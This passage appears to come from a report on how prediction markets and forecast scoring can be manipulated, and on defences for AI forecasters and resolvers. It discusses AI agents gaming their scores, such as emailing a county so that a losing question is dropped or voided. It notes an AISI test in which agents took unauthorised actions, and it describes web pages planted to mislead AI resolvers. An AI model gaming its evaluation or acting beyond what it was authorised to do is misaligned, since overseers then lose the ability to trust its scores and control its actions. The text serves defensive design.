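Here u is what the actual outcome is worth to the organiser, and x is what the organiser would expect it to be worth if the forecast were right. The function g and its slope g′ must never decrease. In the bridge example, u is 1 if the bridge reopens and 0 if it stays shut, x is the forecast probability, and g(x) is 100(1 + x²). The forecast affects the payment only through x, so a participant has no incentive to distinguish between two sets of probabilities with the same average value to the organiser. A county that wanted separate probabilities for June, July and August might therefore learn only how good the overall prospects were.

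The scheme also becomes expensive when many people take part. Shi and colleagues prove that an aligned scheme with n participants may cost the organiser on the order of n times as much as an ordinary one. In a market like Alice and Bob's, scaled to the same $100, the sponsor pays at most $25, however many people trade. If the county promised 100 employees a $100 bonus each, it would owe $10,000 when the bridge reopened.

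Public prediction markets can't meet the condition, since every Yes contract that gains from the bridge reopening is matched by a No contract that loses. Even inside the county, the engineer might hold No contracts on Polymarket that are worth more to him than the bonus. The bonus also rewards any reopening, including one that lasts five minutes or exists only on the county's website.

### Limits on AI forecasters

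Developers have more control over an AI forecaster than an exchange has over its customers. They choose its questions and tools, and they can see what it does.

#### Past events and read-only tools

Training only on past events, as in *Future-as-Label*, rules out event manipulation during training, but the model gets no practice with live questions.

For questions that are still open, developers can let the model read but not write. They have to enforce this outside the model, since AISI's hacking test showed that agents sometimes take actions that nobody authorised. They also have to define reading carefully, because opening a link can confirm a booking or register a vote. Giving the model stored copies of web pages would avoid this problem, though the copies would soon be out of date. A model that can't write also can't ask the county engineer when the steel is due, as an honest human forecaster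 might.

#### Sealed forecasts and separate jobs

A forecast that stays sealed until the event is over can't change the event by influencing readers, but it is also useless to anyone who must decide before then. Developers can publish some forecasts and score only the ones that stay sealed, or use the altered scores that reduce the reward for influencing readers. None of these measures restrains an agent that can change the event directly, for example by paying for a night shift.

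An agent that runs part of a business has to send messages and spend money. Its owner could split the work between one model that acts and is not rewarded for forecast scores, and another that forecasts and has no tools. The owner would also have to hide the forecasts from the acting model, because otherwise the forecaster could affect the event by influencing what that model does.

#### Logs and excluded questions

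If the same agent must both forecast and act, the developer can log every message, payment and file change, and compare the log with the list of forecasting questions before using any score. A system that updates its model every evening, as FutureWorld does, would have to wait for this review. The log may also show only the agent's first step. If the agent asks a contractor about the schedule and the contractor then hires more workers, a reviewer has to judge whether the question caused the hiring.

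The developer can also drop questions about events that the agent could have influenced. For an agent with email, questions about attendance, release dates and words in a speech are obvious ones to drop, while questions about national statistics are safer. If the agent deals with the county, the developer can exclude the Millbrook question before asking for a forecast.

Dropping a question afterwards gives the agent a new incentive to get badly forecast questions dropped. Suppose the agent has forecast 0.9, the barriers are still up on 29 June, and it expects a Brier loss of 0.81. If an email to the county is enough to get the question dropped, sending one removes the loss. The developer could instead assign the maximum loss of 1 whenever the agent, after seeing a question, does something that would have got it dropped. This removes the incentive, but it would also punish an agent that wrote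 to the county about something unrelated, such as a parking permit.

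## Defences against changing the resolution

On 1 July the barriers on the Millbrook Bridge are still up, and a trader with 100,000 Yes contracts can win only through a false ruling. She could tamper with the evidence, for example by getting a false notice onto the county's website, or try to influence whoever makes the ruling.

### Clear rules, several sources and a resolver with no bet

A platform can settle many disputes before anyone has money at stake. Liu and colleagues recommend clearer wording, named sources, cutoff times and rules for awkward cases. If the Strategy market's rules had specified from the start whether the company had to disclose its bitcoin sale by 31 May, Polymarket would not have had to decide this in a later note. A definition of "suit" that mentioned a tie and matching trousers would likewise have settled whether Zelenskyy's jacket counted. But nobody can foresee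 every ambiguity, and clearer rules would probably not have protected the market on Ukraine's mineral deal, where the facts were already clear.

Using several sources would have helped in Paris. Basing the contract on the median of three stations would have protected it from a heater at Charles de Gaulle. An average would have given less protection. If the other two stations had peaked at 18.8°C, a false 21.9°C at the airport would have raised the average by about one degree, enough to change which contract paid. The sources also have to be independent. If five newspapers repeat one news agency's story, a false tip to the agency makes all five reports wrong.

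A ban on voting by people with bets would have stopped the UMA voter known as Scout from ruling on contracts he held. UMA could hardly enforce one, because most of its voters are anonymous and any of them could bet through a friend. A ban also wouldn't prevent bribes or remove the penalty for voting with the minority, which gives even a voter with no bet a reason to join a false majority. Nobody has established why the voters chose Yes on the mineral deal, so it is hard to say whether a ban would have changed that ruling.

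### Paying people who may hold bets

If a platform can't stop bettors from ruling on the outcome, it can try to make honest reports pay more than false ones. In *Crowdsourced Outcome Determination in Prediction Markets*, Freeman, Lahaie and Pennock (2016) designed a market to do this, assuming that nobody can tell which trades belong to the *arbiters*, the people who report the outcome.

Each arbiter reports Yes or No without seeing the other reports. A Yes contract then pays the fraction of arbiters who said Yes, so if seven out of ten say Yes, it pays $0.70. In an ordinary vote, one arbiter's report can change the value of every contract by a full dollar, depending on how the others vote. With ten arbiters and fractional payouts, one report changes each contract's value by ten cents.

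The platform also pairs each arbiter with another at random and pays them if their reports match. Suppose that a match pays $50. An arbiter who finds the bridge open expects 95% of the others to report Yes, while one who finds it closed expects only 5% to. The arbiter who finds it closed therefore expects to earn $47.50 by reporting No and $2.50 by reporting Yes. Lying would cost $45, so it is worthwhile only for an arbiter with more than 450 Yes contracts. On a vaguer question, where the two expectations are 60% and 40%, lying would cost only $10 and be worthwhile for anyone with more than 100 contracts.

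Trading fees pay for this. A 2% fee also keeps the price of the losing side from falling much below two cents, because betting against it at a lower price would cost more than the dollar it could return. That limits how many nearly worthless contracts an arbiter can buy. Freeman and colleagues also recommend assigning arbiters to a market only after trading ends, so nobody can buy contracts knowing they will rule on them.

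The guarantee holds only if each arbiter can spend a limited amount on contracts and the other arbiters are honest. If everybody else reports Yes regardless of what they saw, a false Yes earns the full $50, so the scheme, like UMA, is vulnerable to a false answer that everyone expects. Liu and colleagues point out another obstacle, which is that current platforms sell contracts that pay everything or nothing.

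### Making a false vote cost more than it gains

Because UMA's vote is final, an attacker who wins it leaves the honest voters to pay the penalty, and the system has no way to compensate the traders who lost money. Liu and colleagues would keep the vote for routine disputes and add a reviewer who can punish false votes. Their protocol works as follows:

1. Someone posts a bond and proposes an answer, which stands if nobody challenges it.
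2. After a challenge, the protocol estimates how much a false ruling could gain, for instance from the value of all open contracts. It announces a reward, and voters choose how much stake to commit to the question.
3. The vote goes ahead only if they have committed enough. The winning answer settles the market, and traders can collect their money immediately.
4. The stake behind that answer stays locked for a review period, during which anyone can post a bond and appeal to the reviewer.
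5. If the reviewer finds that the answer was false, the voters who supported it forfeit their stake and their reward. The forfeited stake compensates the affected traders, but the ruling stands.

What counts as enough stake follows from a simple condition:

committed stake ≥ possible gain ÷ share of the vote needed to control it

If an attacker could gain $1 million from a false ruling and needs 65% of the vote to control the outcome, voters must commit at least $1 million ÷ 0.65, or about $1.54 million, to remove the profit. The attacker would then have to put at least $1 million into the vote and would forfeit all of it. If the vote went ahead with only $1.2 million committed, the attacker would need $780,000 and could make a profit of $220,000.

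The protocol lets voters use the same stake to back several markets. A voter with $1 million at stake would lose money by rigging one market to gain $600,000, but rigging two such markets would gain $1.2 million, and the voter would still forfeit only $1 million. The protocol therefore also limits how much of the required backing, across all markets, can depend on any one voter's stake.

Under UMA's penalty, BornTooLate.eth risked only 0.1% of 1.3 million tokens on the mineral deal, but a holder who had committed all of those tokens under this protocol could have lost them all.

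#### What the voters would cost

Voters have to be willing to check the evidence, so Liu and colleagues estimated how much it would cost to reward them for doing so. They used the 3,029 disputed markets from their comparison of stakes and possible gains, excluding the 24 that the voters' combined stake was too small to secure.

There are no records of what it costs a voter to check an answer, so the researchers drew these costs at random. They tried averages of $0.20 (a check with an AI model's help), $1 (about five minutes' work) and $4 (about 20 minutes' work). They ran 1,000 simulations of each market and found the smallest reward that would attract enough stake. For 99% of the markets, this reward was at most about $20, $120 and $480 respectively. Even the highest of these is less than UMA's usual $750 bond, so one forfeited bond could cover the reward.

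Voting on several disputes at once can cost more. Liu and colleagues grouped the markets into 401 batches and used a more cautious method to set the rewards. With checks costing $4 on average, 95% of the batches needed no more than about $435, but the limit for 99% of them was about $4,000.

Rewards can be this low because one or a few large holders often have enough stake to back a market on their own. The protocol then doesn't need to pay many voters, but a single holder may decide the ruling, and traders have to rely on that holder's fear of losing the stake. The simulation also assumes that everyone who votes has checked the evidence and found the right answer. The estimates leave out the cost of the reviewer and what voters lose by having their stake locked up.

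#### Dependence on the reviewer

Liu and colleagues assume that someone appeals every manipulated ruling in time and that the reviewer always decides correctly. If attackers had a one in five chance of escaping the penalty, they would lose an average of only $800,000 from a $1 million stake. Deterring a gain of $1 million would then require the attacker to have $1.25 million at stake, which means a total stake of about $1.92 million. If the attacker can bribe the reviewer, no stake is large enough, and a corrupt reviewer could also take the honest voters' stake.

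The largest markets would depend most on the reviewer, because the protocol can send a market straight to the reviewer when it needs more backing than all the voters' stake can provide. In tests with an imaginary $5 million market, UMA's voters sometimes had too little stake, partly because the stake's dollar value had fallen. The platform could act as reviewer itself, but traders would have to trust an operator again, at least in the hardest cases. The reviewer could also do little about the market on Zelenskyy's suit, where there was no clearly false answer to punish.

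### AI models as resolvers

An AI model holds no bets and can check an answer for a few cents. Wen and colleagues tested five models on 259 disputed Polymarket markets that had since resolved. They told each model to search the web only for information from before UMA's decision, and used its majority answer from three attempts. Depending on the model, these answers matched UMA's rulings in 71% to 90% of the markets. Some models were also very consistent. Qwen Max gave the same answer all three times in 96% of the markets.

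Wen and colleagues measure agreement with UMA rather than accuracy, so they would have counted a model as wrong for rejecting the false Yes on the mineral deal. The models may also have seen later reports despite their instructions. Wen and colleagues don't analyse the 27 markets on which the best model disagreed with UMA, and they propose no rule for when a model should leave the decision to people.

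Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, tested three models, from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta, on 1,189 questions from Kalshi markets that had closed since May 2025, using Kalshi's own rulings as the correct answers. The models read the same search results for each question and answered Yes or No. Each was right 81–82% of the time, compared with 59% for always answering No. A majority vote was right 82.9% of the time, and weighting the votes by the models' confidence raised this to 83.4%.

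Three models did little better than one because they tended to fail on the same questions. If their mistakes had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 91% of the time. But when DeepSeek's model was wrong, Meta's was also wrong 77% of the time.

The models did best on sport and finance, where the vote weighted by confidence was right about 93% of the time. It was right on only 66% of questions about cryptocurrency and 58% of those about companies. Often the search had not found the answer. One question was whether the actor Glen Powell would host *Saturday Night Live* that season. He did, but the articles found by the search listed other hosts, and all three models answered No. On a question about the S&P 500 share index, the search found only old forecasts, and the models treated the lack of a report as a sign that the index had never passed the threshold.

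Kota also let the models read one another's reasoning before they gave a final answer. Accuracy fell to 76%, which Kota blames on confident models talking others out of correct answers. That can't be the main reason, because the models changed a right answer to a wrong one 45 times and a wrong one to a right one 43 times, a net loss of two, while the total number of correct answers fell by about 80. Even when all three models had agreed before any discussion, they were right only 80% of the time, compared with 88% for unanimous answers in the version without debate. Something else probably differed between the two versions, so the experiment is weak evidence on whether debate hurts accuracy.

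#### When to ask a person

In the version without debate, agreement and confidence together gave a useful warning of mistakes. Kota counted average confidence as high if it was above 0.91, the median for all the questions.

| Models' answers | Average confidence | Questions | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three agree | High | 563 | 97.9% |
| All three agree | Low | 415 | 75.4% |
| Two against one | High | 46 | 56.5% |
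| Two against one | Low | 165 | 58.2% |

Kota suggests that the models could settle the first group and leave the rest to people. The models would make about 12 false rulings in 563, and people would judge the other 626 questions. The models might be less accurate on new questions, because Kota set the dividing line using the same questions that measured their accuracy. The study also doesn't measure how often people would be right. Kota also proposes letting the models answer that the evidence is insufficient, which might have prevented the mistake about Powell.

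Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier. Newer models may interpret evidence better, but they can still be wrong when the search misses the crucial report.

#### Planted text

An AI resolver that searches the web may also read pages written to mislead it. Kota names this risk but did not test it. All three models read the same search results, so one convincing false page could mislead them all, and their unanimous answer might then go through without a human check. The 97.9% accuracy was measured on ordinary questions and could be much lower on questions somebody is trying to manipulate.

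Developers can reduce the risk by restricting the resolver to named sources and requiring confirmation from an independent one. They should also design the resolver to treat everything it reads as evidence and never as instructions. If a lot of money depends on a ruling, a person should check it, even when the models agree.

### Hiding the forecasts from the resolver

A resolver who knows who stands to gain may favour one answer even without a bribe. *Blinding* means giving the resolver the question, the rules and the evidence, but not the forecasts, the forecasters' arguments or the names of people who have bet.

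Turtel and colleagues blinded their AI resolver in this way. A company that scores its employees' forecasts could get similar protection by asking someone in another department to rule on the questions without seeing the forecasts.

Resolvers of public markets are harder to blind, because anyone can see the price and UMA's voters know their own bets. Some resolvers consult the price deliberately. Kota describes an AI resolver built by UMA that compares its answers with live Polymarket prices to catch mistakes. This makes sense as long as the price reflects what traders know about the event. During a dispute, however, traders may be betting on the ruling itself. If the resolver consults the price then, someone who moves the price may also influence the ruling.

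Blinding also does not protect against false evidence. A forecaster that gets a false story about the bridge into the local paper can mislead a resolver who has never seen its forecast.

### Dropping unclear questions

When the evidence remains unclear, a platform can *void* the question, which means leaving it out of the scores or cancelling the bets. This is often fairer than guessing, but it gives people a reason to make a clear question look unclear.

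A forecaster who gave a probability of 0.9 that the bridge would reopen can escape a loss of 0.81 when it stays shut by getting the question voided, like the agent that emails the county to get a question dropped. The forecaster might produce a photograph of a works van on the bridge and argue that the rules never defined "reopen". The forecaster only has to convince the resolver that the answer is doubtful, not that the bridge reopened. If the bridge had reopened, the forecaster would have lost only 0.01 and would have had little reason to argue. Requests to void a question will therefore come mostly from people whose forecasts have failed.

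Voiding can also make a proper scoring rule reward the wrong forecast. Suppose each of 100 questions has a 60% chance of resolving Yes, and forecasters get half of the No answers voided. About 60 Yes answers and 20 No answers remain, so about 75% of the scored questions resolve Yes. The forecast that scores best is then 0.75, although the true chance is 0.6. A forecaster who could void every No would get a perfect score by always forecasting 1.

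A trader's incentive to get a contract voided depends on what a voided contract pays. UMA's voters can choose an even split, which pays $0.50 per contract. A trader who bought 100,000 Yes contracts at $0.02 would then collect $50,000 on a $2,000 stake. If the platform instead refunded what each holder had paid, this trader would make no profit. But people who bought Yes at higher prices and should have lost would still get their money back.

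#### A third of the questions without an answer

Han and colleagues had to drop many questions from FutureWorld because the software couldn't retrieve an answer at the scheduled time. Over five days, this happened to an average of 35.65% of the questions. They attribute it to reporting delays and to postponed or cancelled events. Their agents could only search the web, so gaming doesn't explain the figure.

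At 500 questions a day, however, about 178 are dropped, and a developer could easily overlook a few more that an agent had deliberately made unclear. The missing answers may also distort training even when nobody is cheating. If the software drops postponed events that should count as No, the model learns from a sample in which too many events happen on schedule.

If a question is dropped, FutureWorld discards all four attempts at it, so training wouldn't directly reward an agent for getting the question dropped, but it wouldn't correct the bad forecast either. The danger is greater on a leaderboard, where removing a loss of 0.81 immediately improves the forecaster's average.

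#### Making doubt less rewarding

A platform can write the grounds for voiding a question into the rules and let a blinded resolver decide whether they apply. It can also wait longer before giving up on an answer. Han and colleagues do this in a separate daily benchmark, where they look up answers two days after releasing the questions so that more questions resolve.

A harsher rule would give a voided forecast the worst loss it could have received, which is 0.81 for a forecast of 0.9. Nobody would then gain by having a question voided. But honest forecasters would move towards 0.5 on any question that looked likely to be voided, because 0.5 has the smallest worst possible loss. A gentler option is to review each forecaster's voided questions and, if most of them had been heading for bad scores, check who raised the doubts.

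### When the ruling is correct

None of these defences stops a trader who pays for the night shift and gets the bridge open by 30 June, because Yes is then the correct ruling. Voters who forced a No ruling in protest could forfeit their stake under Liu and colleagues' protocol.

A platform could take away a manipulator's profit by voiding any market whose event she had manipulated. But it would then have to prove her motive, and everyone who had bet on No would have a reason to accuse her.

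Stronger protection for rulings may also make event manipulation relatively more attractive. Even if the cost of corrupting the vote rose to $1 million, the night shift would still cost $4,000.
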